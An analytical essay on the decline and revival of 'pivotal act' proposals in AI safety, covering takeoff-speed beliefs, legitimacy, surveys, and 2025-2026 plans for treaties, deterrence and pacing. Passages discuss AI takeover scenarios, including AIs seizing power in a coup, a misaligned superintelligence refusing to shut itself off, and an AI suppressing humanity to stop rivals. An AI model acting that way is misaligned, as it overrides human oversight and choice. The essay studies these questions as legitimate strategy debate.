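The others in that discussion compared degrees of "trying" to win a debate with a $1,000 prize. A person might look for a persuasive argument, or might realize they could make more money by hijacking the live broadcast to advertise a business. One critic pointed out that humans already try in the first way and still cannot carry out a pivotal act, so an AI that could do so must search harder and more widely for ways to get what it wants. Shah replied that an AI could become more capable by searching the same range of plans more efficiently, without considering wilder ones. If he is right, an AI could perform something like a pivotal act safely. He is therefore one of the few critics whose disagreement with Yudkowsky makes such an act look easier.

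Kulveit, the AI safety researcher whose comment gave pivotal acts a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution, thought developers would increasingly want aligned systems as AI became more powerful. Aligned systems work better, and alignment tools help developers design competitive products. He did not claim this would be enough to make AI safe, but he thought such pressures could add up to safety without any single event that people would recognise at the time as decisive. He also argued that the concept of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

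### One intuition behind several reasons

Kulveit also doubted that people had been convinced by the arguments they gave. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that people start with a deep intuition about whether the possible kinds of intelligent system vary smoothly or in jumps, then look for arguments and mostly find ones that fit it.

His evidence was that MIRI's views are more correlated than he would expect if each rested on separate arguments. People there expect a sudden change in how AIs work and a jump in what individual systems can do. They also place most of their hope in a sudden change for the better, even though a sudden danger doesn't require a sudden solution.

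Bensinger said that Kulveit had misunderstood almost every part of his view. He answered that people have to judge continuity case by case, since nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot. Kulveit had also suggested that people who expect doom will favour risky plans because they have little to lose. Bensinger agreed in general but denied that this applied to pivotal acts, which he compared to the specific key needed for a specific lock.

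If Kulveit is right, takeoff beliefs and support for pivotal acts could be strongly linked without either causing the other, because both would come from the same intuition. Convincing people that takeoff will be fast might then do little to revive support, since someone who accepted a forecast of very rapid progress could still instinctively look for many small measures. This is hard to check because people have limited insight into where their intuitions come from. Kulveit's suspicion applies equally to people who believe in smooth change, including himself.

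### Why the credit cannot simply be divided

Even if everyone reported their reasons accurately, counting those reasons would not show how much of the decline each one caused. Suppose that 90 people gave up on pivotal acts, and that 40 mention only takeoff speed, 15 only legitimacy and 35 both. These numbers are invented because real ones can't be estimated from the nine people above.

One possibility is that, for the 35 people who gave both reasons, either one alone would have been enough to end their support. In that case, 40 people would return if everyone came to expect a fast takeoff, and 15 would return if someone answered all the legitimacy objections instead. The other 35 would return only if both happened. Dividing those 35 evenly between the two reasons attributes 57.5 people to speed and 32.5 to legitimacy, or about 64% and 36%. But that split is only an accounting convention,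 because no change in beliefs would bring back 57.5 people.

Now assume that neither reason alone would have made the 35 drop their support. They disliked the idea of one group overruling the world but would have put up with it in an emergency. A return of fast-takeoff beliefs would then bring back 75 people, while answering the legitimacy objections would bring back 50. These add up to 125, more than the number who left, because both figures include the 35.

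| What changes | People who return if either reason was enough | People who return if both were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone expects a fast takeoff | 40 of 90 (44%) | 75 of 90 (83%) |
| Nobody has legitimacy objections | 15 of 90 (17%) | 50 of 90 (56%) |

People could therefore give the same reasons for dropping their support whether takeoff beliefs explain less than half of the decline or most of it. It would be better to ask whether they would support a pivotal act if they became convinced that takeoff would be fast. The EA Forum commenter came close to saying yes, but only for a project that was already far ahead. Critch's objections to planning an act mostly apply at any takeoff speed, so legitimacy concerns alone were probably enough for him.

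### What people did not say

Public statements also leave out the views of people who chose not to share them. Another participant in the EA Forum discussion had thought pivotal acts were an obviously important idea but avoided talking about them because public discussion might give bad actors ideas, and because people who were better at mathematics, philosophy and alignment presumably knew all this already and were considering it in private.

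This participant was silent but not opposed, and neither reason was about takeoff or legitimacy. The second reason was probably common. If many people assume that experts are working on something behind closed doors, nobody may be working on it. Bensinger replied that there are few leading researchers and their attention is divided among hundreds of tasks, so important questions easily go unexamined. He recommended first thinking privately and talking with friends on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, then contacting more people, and finally posting in public if there was no strong reason to keep quiet.

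If Bensinger is right in guessing that most supporters were unwilling to speak openly, the decline could look much larger than it was. Suppose 50 of 100 researchers privately think a pivotal act is necessary, and 80% of them would say so publicly, making 40 public supporters. Later, 40 still think so, but only 30% of them would say it, leaving 12. Public support has fallen by 70%, but private support has fallen by only 20%. A historian who read only the public statements would look for a reason most supporters changed their minds, when most of the drop came from supporters feeling less able to speak.

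There is some evidence of this kind of pressure in AI safety more generally. In 2026 Bensinger wrote on X that effective altruists were too strategic about what they said in public. He had in mind Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and people around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety since renamed Coefficient Giving. He accused them of playing down their fears to look credible and gain influence, and of dismissing unwelcome strategies by appealing to modesty.

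Scott Alexander replied that this was not true. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander thought these people honestly disagreed with MIRI, and that MIRI was treating the disagreement as a failure to speak plainly. But he accepted that Open Philanthropy chose its public words carefully. He also suspected that Amodei's writing about the risks sometimes sounds odd because Amodei wants to convey that they are serious while signalling that he is not one of "those MIRI people".

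Someone who knew Open Philanthropy's AI researchers well disagreed with both of them. This person had never felt pressure from those researchers to play down concerns, and thought Amodei's main audience had never heard of MIRI. The same person agreed that some effective altruists are shy about what they believe.

The argument was about how openly to talk about extinction and whether to call for a pause, and none of the participants mentioned pivotal acts. If Alexander is right that people gain credibility by keeping their distance from MIRI, they also have a reason to avoid the idea most closely associated with it, whatever they privately think. That is only an inference. Much of the testimony about self-censorship comes from Bensinger, who in 2022 and 2026 attributed to social pressure what the people he was criticising, or their defenders, considered a difference of opinion.

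## People whose takeoff beliefs and strategy do not match

People's stated reasons can mislead, so it helps to compare the takeoff speed they expect with the strategy they recommend. If takeoff beliefs alone determined support for a pivotal act, everyone who expects a fast takeoff would support one and nobody else would. Exceptions in either direction show that something else matters too.

Sorting people by their takeoff beliefs can only be rough, because they mean different things by "fast". In the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a critical rereading of Yudkowsky's essay, one participant recalled being asked around 2018 why a fast takeoff seemed implausible. This person found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. Christiano's economic definition seemed to them a totally different idea, and they had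 no firm view on it.

The top row of the table lists people who give a fast takeoff a substantial chance, and the bottom row lists people whose arguments assume a gradual one.

| | Thinks the world may need a decisive act | Opposes a pivotal act or sees no need for one |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a fast takeoff seriously | Yudkowsky, Bensinger | Christiano, Buterin, probably Wei Dai |
| Argues from a gradual takeoff | Kokotajlo (in 2019), Herd | Ngo, Kulveit |

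Yudkowsky, Bensinger, Ngo and Kulveit fit the simple explanation, and the other five do not. The count means little, because it covers only people who happened to write their views down. Some of the five are better counterexamples than others, so each is worth checking.

### Christiano's odds

In a discussion of the 2021 MIRI conversations, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own economic test, but only 10 to 20% on "the kind of crazier world Eliezer imagines". He gave similar odds to several other strange outcomes, such as no great acceleration at all, or a single power that stops economic growth before it gets that fast.

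In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano thought the step from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisable world would more likely take years than decades, with a real chance of months. He thought AI systems might seize power in an abrupt coup that gave humans little opportunity to resist. He also had little faith in governments. In 2019 he had put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at 50-50, and the response to COVID-19 had lowered his confidence.

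He still called pivotal acts misguided, partly for the reasons about gradual risk reduction and hard power described earlier. He also thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond, and how "toxic" such a plan is. The first two are feasibility objections and the third is a legitimacy objection.

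His other argument was that preferring a takeover by a lab to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence about how governments behave, and he saw no sign that Yudkowsky knew enough to have it. Getting governments to restrict AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thought the chance of it was much higher than the chance Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving at all. This argument doesn't depend on a slow takeoff if governments act before takeoff begins.

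Christiano is still an imperfect counterexample, because the 10 to 20% matters more for a pivotal act than the 30%. Suppose that having a plan for a pivotal act would cut the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points in the sudden, one-project takeoff Yudkowsky describes. In every other future, the plan is useless and raises the risk by 4 points by causing racing and distrust. The plan then does more good than harm only if the chance of the sudden takeoff is above one in six, which is within Christiano's range. With these invented numbers, someone could oppose the plan at 10% and support it at 20% without changing their views on legitimacy.

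A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had talked to him a few days earlier reported that he had lowered his odds of a slow takeoff, as he defines it, to 40%. If his opposition to pivotal acts rested mainly on his takeoff beliefs, it should have softened, but the commenter did not mention the subject.

The report is second-hand. The other 60% also includes the possibility that growth never speeds up that much, not just fast takeoff. Christiano's test can also fail while AI improves smoothly. In a separate discussion, another participant offered to bet at 2:1 that the economic prediction would fail, but acknowledged that AI progress so far had been surprisingly smooth. So Christiano may have become much less confident in his economic forecast without coming to expect that one project will leap ahead.

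### Wei Dai and the problems nobody can see

Wei Dai's opposition goes back to 2004 by his account, long before the debate over pivotal acts. He originally opposed MIRI's plan for a small group to build a sovereign AI.

Dai's main reason was that a small team would run into "illegible" safety problems, meaning ones it could not recognise as problems. A team can postpone launch until it has solved the problems it knows about, but it has no reason to wait for a solution to an illegible one. It would sincerely believe that its AI was safe and launch it. Dai proposed instead that people delay AI and use the time to produce more geniuses through embryo selection or cloning.

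His objections were mainly about competence and safety, not the team's lack of authorisation. A public vote in favour would not have helped the team find the hidden problems. Another participant in the debate did object on grounds of legitimacy, recalling that MIRI kept its research closed, trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and had a plan that would probably disempower some governments and might leave MIRI ruling the world.

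Dai also doubts Yudkowsky's later plan to build a limited AI for a pivotal act. He thinks Yudkowsky is often seriously wrong or overconfident, and he suggested that this third strategy might be seriously wrong too, since Yudkowsky had already dropped the first two.

An alignment researcher answered that this argument proves too much. Many people wrongly trust their own encryption systems, but an expert can still know that a system is secure against certain attacks under certain mathematical assumptions. The researcher considered limited AI a bad plan only because it is extremely difficult, and thought that carrying it out might be right if many surprising insights made it look feasible and survived thorough scrutiny.

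The two of them disagree about how far a careful group can trust its own judgement, and takeoff speed does not settle that. A fast takeoff would make Dai's worry more serious, because the team would have less time to discover what it had missed and outsiders less time to point it out. He is only "probably" in the top row because his objection applies whether or not he expects a sudden leap. Someone could therefore reject the plan without first deciding that takeoff would be gradual.

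Buterin is the clearest example in the top row of someone who objects on legitimacy grounds, because he kept opposing control by a small group even when he thought superintelligence might be close.

### Expecting a sudden leap and doing something else

Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects a sharp takeoff, in which a much more powerful kind of AI appears suddenly in an unprepared world. He therefore does not belong in the bottom left of the table, with people who want decisive protection even if takeoff is gradual, though he might seem to because of his 2022 post on what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs.

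Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design that has changed little since they split from chimpanzees. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not have it. He expects that once someone finds it, training a human-level AI will take something like one consumer gaming chip. He estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety disagree with him and see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

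Some of his readers drew conclusions about strategy. One wrote that if he is right, AI governance is hopeless and the field is back where MIRI was before 2021, needing to solve alignment before anyone invents AGI. The takeoff explanation predicts this reaction, although the reader returned to MIRI's research goal and did not mention a pivotal act.

Others debated whether one AI should ever hold a decisive strategic advantage, since that would create a single point of failure. A less worried reader replied that it would also be a single point of success, and that a world with hundreds of powerful AIs could have hundreds of points where everything might go wrong. The same reader thought it sounded like a decent plan to create many brilliant, unusually kind human-like minds and more or less hand them the world.

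Cheap AGI would make a pivotal act more necessary but also harder. Another reader estimates that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime already costs around $200,000, and should cost about $30,000 in five years. If that were enough to build AGI, thousands of groups could afford it, and governments could not stop them all by watching a few large data centres. But a pivotal act would then have to cover every gaming computer on Earth, including new ones.

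Byrnes himself has responded by spending his time on research into what reward function could give an AI something like human social instincts, so that it does not become a ruthless sociopath. A reward function is the signal a learning system is trained to increase. In early 2026, when Liron pressed him for his probability of doom in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he reluctantly picked 90%, with caveats.

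He would like AGI to arrive later, but doubts that current campaigns will delay it. The campaigns focus on language models, whereas he thinks the dangerous work comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish openly. Some of these researchers can use the campaigns as an argument for their alternatives to language models.

Byrnes therefore accepts that the danger is extreme, that it will arrive suddenly and that existing attempts to slow it are weak. Those beliefs have not led him to campaign for pivotal acts, but they don't make him an opponent either, so he isn't in the table. An AI with good motives might still have to stop others, and his research would be useful to someone planning to do that.

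### Wanting a decisive act in a gradual takeoff

The people in the bottom left of the table think somebody may have to act even without a sudden leap. Kokotajlo hoped in 2019 that a leading project would help the United Nations enforce a ban, and Herd argues that someone may need to stop AGI from spreading even in a slow takeoff.

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* gives the most developed argument for this position, which depends on attackers having the advantage. The post considers what would follow from a decentralised takeoff but does not predict one, so it shows that the position is coherent but does not add anyone to the table.

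The danger in a gradual takeoff comes mostly from repetition. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance per year of losing control of an AGI. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them loses control is more than 99%. If a single failure kills everyone, somebody has to prevent the first one, however slowly the technology arrived. But if the rest of the world can contain 99% of such failures, the chance of an uncontained one falls to about 5%, and a pivotal act that risked a war would be hard to justify.

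In a debate over "foom", the idea that an AI will improve itself explosively, one participant thought that foom was not essential to the case for AI being dangerous. Another replied that without a rapid takeoff by a single AI, humanity would have more than one chance to get alignment right.

### Supporters on condition

Some people oppose pivotal acts in general but would support one in some situations, so the column they belong in depends on how they are asked. The best-known case is Scott Alexander, who argued that a project able to destroy all its competitors should infer that takeoff is fast. He made this argument after reading Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, which he discussed in *Practically-a-book review* (2022).

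A project's ability to stop all its rivals can be evidence of a fast takeoff. Suppose a researcher gives fast takeoff a 10% chance, and thinks that some project would gain this ability in half of fast takeoffs but only 2% of gradual ones. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 50 would have a fast takeoff and such a project, and 18 would have a gradual takeoff and such a project. A project that gains the ability should therefore put the chance of a fast takeoff at 50 out of 68, or about 74%. So the researcher can consistently call pivotal acts irrelevant today and still want that project to perform one.

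The result depends heavily on how rare such a project would be in a gradual takeoff. If Kokotajlo is right that a lead can grow without a sudden jump, the figure might be 10% instead of 2%. There would be 90 gradual futures with such a project, and the chance of a fast takeoff would be only 36%. The project might still want to act, but it could no longer be confident that it lacked the time to ask anyone else.

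Alexander's project also has to judge its own abilities correctly, and it has strong reasons to overrate them. If five labs each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they can safely stop everyone else, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 23%. Alexander also infers too much from the failure of regulation. Rules may have failed to stop a project because it hid its work, and the same rules might still stop its less secretive rivals.

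The researcher who compared alignment to encryption set a different condition for building AGI first. This person had signed the Superintelligence Statement, a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and thought nobody should build AGI. But if someone was going to build it anyway, they thought it might be right to build it first, given a way to make an aligned and preferably limited one. A change in takeoff beliefs would not satisfy this condition, which depends on whether others will stop and whether alignment works.

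### What surveys have measured

Surveys cover more people than the nine in the table, but the best-known ones measured only related beliefs. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published answers from 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they had contacted. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. In one scenario, taken from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI quickly became able to dominate the world.

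The EA Forum commenter who explained why researchers ignored pivotal acts cited this survey as giving at least 10% to futures where an act would be possible. But that figure assumes a catastrophe occurs, so it can be much higher than the probability of a fast takeoff. If a fast takeoff ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a gradual one 10% of the time, someone who thinks fast takeoffs cause a tenth of all catastrophes would put the chance of a fast takeoff at only about 1.4%. So researchers could have given these answers and still considered a sudden takeoff very unlikely.

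In late 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed people who knew about the governance of advanced AI, and published the results in 2023. Of the 229 people it contacted, 107 responded. They described how they thought the world could get through the arrival of advanced AI, and rated 53 intermediate goals by how they would feel about each getting more funding. The written descriptions are the most relevant to pivotal acts. The ratings are less useful because someone who thinks a pivotal act will eventually be necessary might still want to fund regulation now.

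In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question was about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of those who answered thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

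This suggests that belief in an intelligence explosion is common outside AI safety. But a speed-up over almost five years could still count as gradual, and the question did not cover whether one project would pull ahead. Most of these researchers have probably never heard of pivotal acts.

None of the three surveys was designed to measure support for pivotal acts, let alone to find out what would change it.

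### A question that would separate the causes

A better survey would describe a situation without using "pivotal act" or "fast takeoff". Larsen's complaint about the vagueness of takeoff speeds applies here, since two people who ticked the same box might be agreeing with different claims. The question could read as follows, with the survey randomly choosing one of the options in each pair of brackets:

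> Over the past [two months / five years], AI has gone from roughly human level to far beyond it. One project has an AI that its operators can safely direct. The project could use it to permanently stop everyone else from building AGI by disabling their hardware, without killing anyone. [No government has / Most governments have] approved this. Should the project do it?

The wording specifies the project's lead and the safety of its AI, so respondents' beliefs about them cannot affect the answers. The survey would need to ask about those beliefs separately, by having respondents estimate how likely any project is to reach this position in two months and in five years. Otherwise it would miss people who reject pivotal acts because they expect a gradual takeoff in which no project gets far enough ahead.

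Another question should be whether an AI project should start preparing now for such an act. Critch mostly objects to preparation, and someone could approve of the act in the imagined emergency while opposing any plan for it.

Here is one set of invented results, showing the share who answer yes:

| | No government has approved | Most governments have approved |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 15% | 60% |
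| Five years | 5% | 30% |

Compared with the five-year case without approval, a fast takeoff alone adds 10 points and approval alone adds 25. If the two effects were additive, 40% would say yes when both are present. The actual figure is 60%, so the combination adds another 20 points. These would be people for whom speed and approval matter together, and they can't be identified by counting the reasons people give. If speed made no difference with or without approval, a return of fast-takeoff beliefs could revive support only by persuading people that some project will have the necessary lead.

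Respondents would need anonymity, because Bensinger may be right that most supporters are unwilling to speak openly. For sensitive subjects, survey researchers can show half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus the sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, and the difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement.

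The method needs far more people than the field can supply. If each half had 100 people, and their answers typically varied by about one statement, the margin of error would be around 28 percentage points.

Asking directly with a credible promise of anonymity would give better estimates, but the sample would still be small. If 100 people each saw one of the four versions, each version would get 25 answers, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Showing everyone all four versions would help, but people who noticed what was changing might adjust their answers to look consistent. The survey could check for this by randomizing the order and analyzing first answers separately.

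## What was proposed when fast-takeoff expectations returned

In 2025 and 2026 many people again expected a fast takeoff. If researchers had lost interest in pivotal acts mainly because they expected gradual progress, some of them should have returned to the idea, but very few did so in public. Most prominent proposals from these years were for labs or governments to slow AI down, and those that relied on force would usually have states use it.

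### How far the expectation came back

In April 2025, *AI 2027* described AI going from superhuman programmer to superintelligence within months, in 2027. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, disappointed many people. Until autumn 2026, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, still put the arrival of an AI that could take over AI research at around 2030.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". On 28 September the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on what would happen if this feedback ran out of control. According to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the result could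 be an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. One piece of evidence was Anthropic's report that AI systems did 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

The evidence that moved forecasters most appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal benchmark scores, computing budgets and staff surveys at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the best estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with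 a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

That figure is less certain than its interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

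Forecasters still shifted toward expecting faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Its members give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz thinks an AI that can take over AI research is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027.

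Others were sceptical, including the futurist Ramez Naam (2026), who published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability would speed up research by less than the one before, and that further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up, though METR's report has since weakened this point, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Some researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, also doubted METR's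 findings. One of their objections, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, was that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyses the feedback loop mathematically and argues that capability would not become infinite at a fixed date as easily as recent economic models suggest. This depends on the generation time, meaning how long one trip round the loop takes. Suppose each generation of AI doubles capability, the first takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The build times of 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on add up to 12 months, so every future generation would arrive within a year.

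If generation times shrink more slowly, growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose the first generation takes 6 months, the second 6/2, the third 6/3 and so on. The total time then increases without limit as generations are added. Growth is still faster than exponential, since the first ten generations take about 18 months and the next ten only about four. Ord's result therefore rules out much less than it may seem to, because Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act required only a takeoff too quick for anyone else to respond to, not infinite growth.

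The takeoff people came to expect in 2026 differs from the one Yudkowsky described: it is a steady acceleration that began with several labs near the front. METR studied only Anthropic, so its report cannot show whether one lab is pulling away. A lab that works at twice the old pace for a year extends its lead by a year of old-pace progress if its nearest rival does not speed up, but by nothing if the rival speeds up just as much. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors nevertheless thought an intelligence explosion could turn modest leads into decisive ones, the premise on which a unilateral act depends.

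### A pivotal act that leaves the choice to others

One person, Otto Barten, did return to the pivotal act and gave takeoff as the reason. His organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, tries to inform the public about the danger from AI. In 2025 he wrote that GPT-5 had disappointed many people while interesting new approaches seemed to be emerging. Some were therefore returning to an older picture, in which a new kind of AI needs little computing power, improves suddenly and leaves a single superintelligence in charge. This case for a fast takeoff rested on doubts about language models, whereas people a year later expected one because those models had succeeded.

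Barten thought the traditional pivotal act focused too much on hardware. If an AI destroyed the world's GPUs, people would build new ones. If it forbade them to, without explaining why, they would rebel, and the AI would have to suppress them permanently. He saw this suppression as the core of the act, because an AI that is suppressing humanity has many ways to prevent a rival, whether or not it destroys GPUs.

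He proposed a "gentle foom" instead. A lab's aligned superintelligence, about to improve itself explosively, would demonstrate its abilities without harming anyone, and would try hard not to break laws or damage property. It would tell people that AI could kill them all and that regulation could prevent this. Then it would switch itself off and leave humanity to decide whether to regulate AI and hardware.

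Barten's proposal keeps the most contested feature of a pivotal act, a single project that builds superintelligence first, but drops the use of force. Critch had suggested in 2022 that labs show influential outsiders their alarming capabilities, but his version required years in which AI was frightening and not yet catastrophic. Barten's AI would give the warning during the takeoff, so the idea could work even if no one had been persuaded by earlier systems.

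The proposal still needs time after the demonstration. If the lab is four months ahead and the demonstration takes one, governments have three months to agree on rules and enforce them before a rival reaches the same point. Barten also assumes that the AI would need little computing power, which makes enforcement harder because many groups could build one.

A lab considering any pivotal act also has to know in advance that takeoff is fast, that it has no close rival, and that the act will work. In a discussion of what to do in such a world, one commenter could think of only a few ways to justify acting. One was to choose an act that works only if these beliefs are right and otherwise fails harmlessly. Another was game theory of the sort that led the mathematician John von Neumann to favour a preemptive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

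A demonstration nearly meets the first description, since little happens if the AI turns out to be unimpressive. But the failure is not harmless if the lab is wrong about alignment. A misaligned superintelligence has no reason to switch itself off, and the lab would discover this when the AI was most capable.

### Plans that put the force in the hands of states

The idea that one actor should get far ahead and then use its lead to stop the race had already reappeared in 2024, this time with a state as the actor. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected the US government to take some form of control over building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the United States and its allies to gain a comfortable lead, use part of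 it to work on safety, and offer China and other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up the race.

Aschenbrenner's plan has a similar structure to the one in Yudkowsky's 2017 document, but gives the US government the role that Yudkowsky gave to a trusted project. Aschenbrenner also expected a fast takeoff, and thought a small lead would become overwhelming military power. He is the clearest example of someone who reasoned from a fast takeoff to a plan in which one side overrules the rest, although the plan would begin with an offer.

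In 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that a project like this would provoke the countries it was meant to outpace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They thought states could already deter one another. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

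Sabotage of this kind achieves part of what a pivotal act would, because it stops others from building a dangerous AI whether or not they agree to stop. Unlike the acts Yudkowsky had in mind, it doesn't require an AGI. Training a leading model in 2025 took a very large building full of chips, which a state could find and hit with ordinary weapons. A strike would only delay the target, so the threat of sabotage has to last as long as the danger does.

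Deterrence also depends on takeoff speed. A state has to notice that its rival is pulling ahead, decide that the lead would be intolerable, and act before the rival's AI can defend itself. If this takes four months, the state has plenty of time in a two-year takeoff but not enough in a two-month one. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to strike early, on weak evidence. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors seem to have had a similar concern when they asked policymakers to clarify how deterrence would apply around an intelligence explosion, to avoid unexpected escalation.

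Other strategists wanted the United States to avoid committing to a single approach. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, described a paper by the research organisation RAND whose "Freedom of Action" strategy aims to secure American advantage and also "ensure humanity's survival with agency". RAND recommends that the government invest in AI safety, learn to monitor AI projects at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying possible agreements and prepare emergency plans. Because nobody knows how takeoff will go, the strategy leaves the government able to pursue either a lead or a treaty. It doesn't call for the United States to stop everyone else, but following it would make the government better able to do so.

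### A treaty with an enforcement clause

Researchers at MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act originated, produced the most detailed plan for governments to achieve the same goal together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

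The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit, so the ban would cover runs of a size that developers have already completed. To prevent evasion, states would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

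Developers could still improve AI by finding better algorithms, so the treaty would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the rules harder to verify. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The research restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't detect a research idea by its electricity use.

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks. Under their proposal, the coalition would press reluctant countries with incentives and sanctions, and could disrupt a project that threatened to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky had asked Critch what would happen to states that wanted no part in a global immune system, and countries that refused to join would be in that position. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they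 think the current race creates a greater one. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

They think automated AI research could produce vastly superhuman AI within months or a few years, so they want states to stop before anyone can automate it. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might gain a couple of years. A forecast of fast takeoff could also justify one project acting alone, but they use it as a reason for the two strongest states to act early.

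In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and three colleagues published another plan for delay, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Under the plan, humanity puts off superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also deliberately set up "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing hardware if the arrangement broke down. States thus use the threat of destroying chips, Yudkowsky's old example of a pivotal act, to make the agreement last.

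Publishing the research and letting others catch up would also remove the lead that a unilateral act needs. The plan would pause AI progress in the mid-2030s, at the level of systems that outperform top human experts. If nobody has solved alignment by then, the pause can continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he did not expect people to solve it in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan a wish list, not a prediction, so it isn't evidence of what the group thinks governments will do.

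### Slowing down by agreement between labs

The proposals that attracted most attention in 2026 asked for much less. Many people in AI signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier". Don't Worry About the Vase's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes a commentator who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not bolting on a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, unless the driver can turn the engine off. In the commentator's view, most signers wanted AI to keep improving but did not want an intelligence explosion.

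Amodei's September essay made the idea more concrete by proposing that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for the other labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed his call to slow down, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *AI #197* reports that by early December Amodei had published a second part with a five-part plan for legislation.

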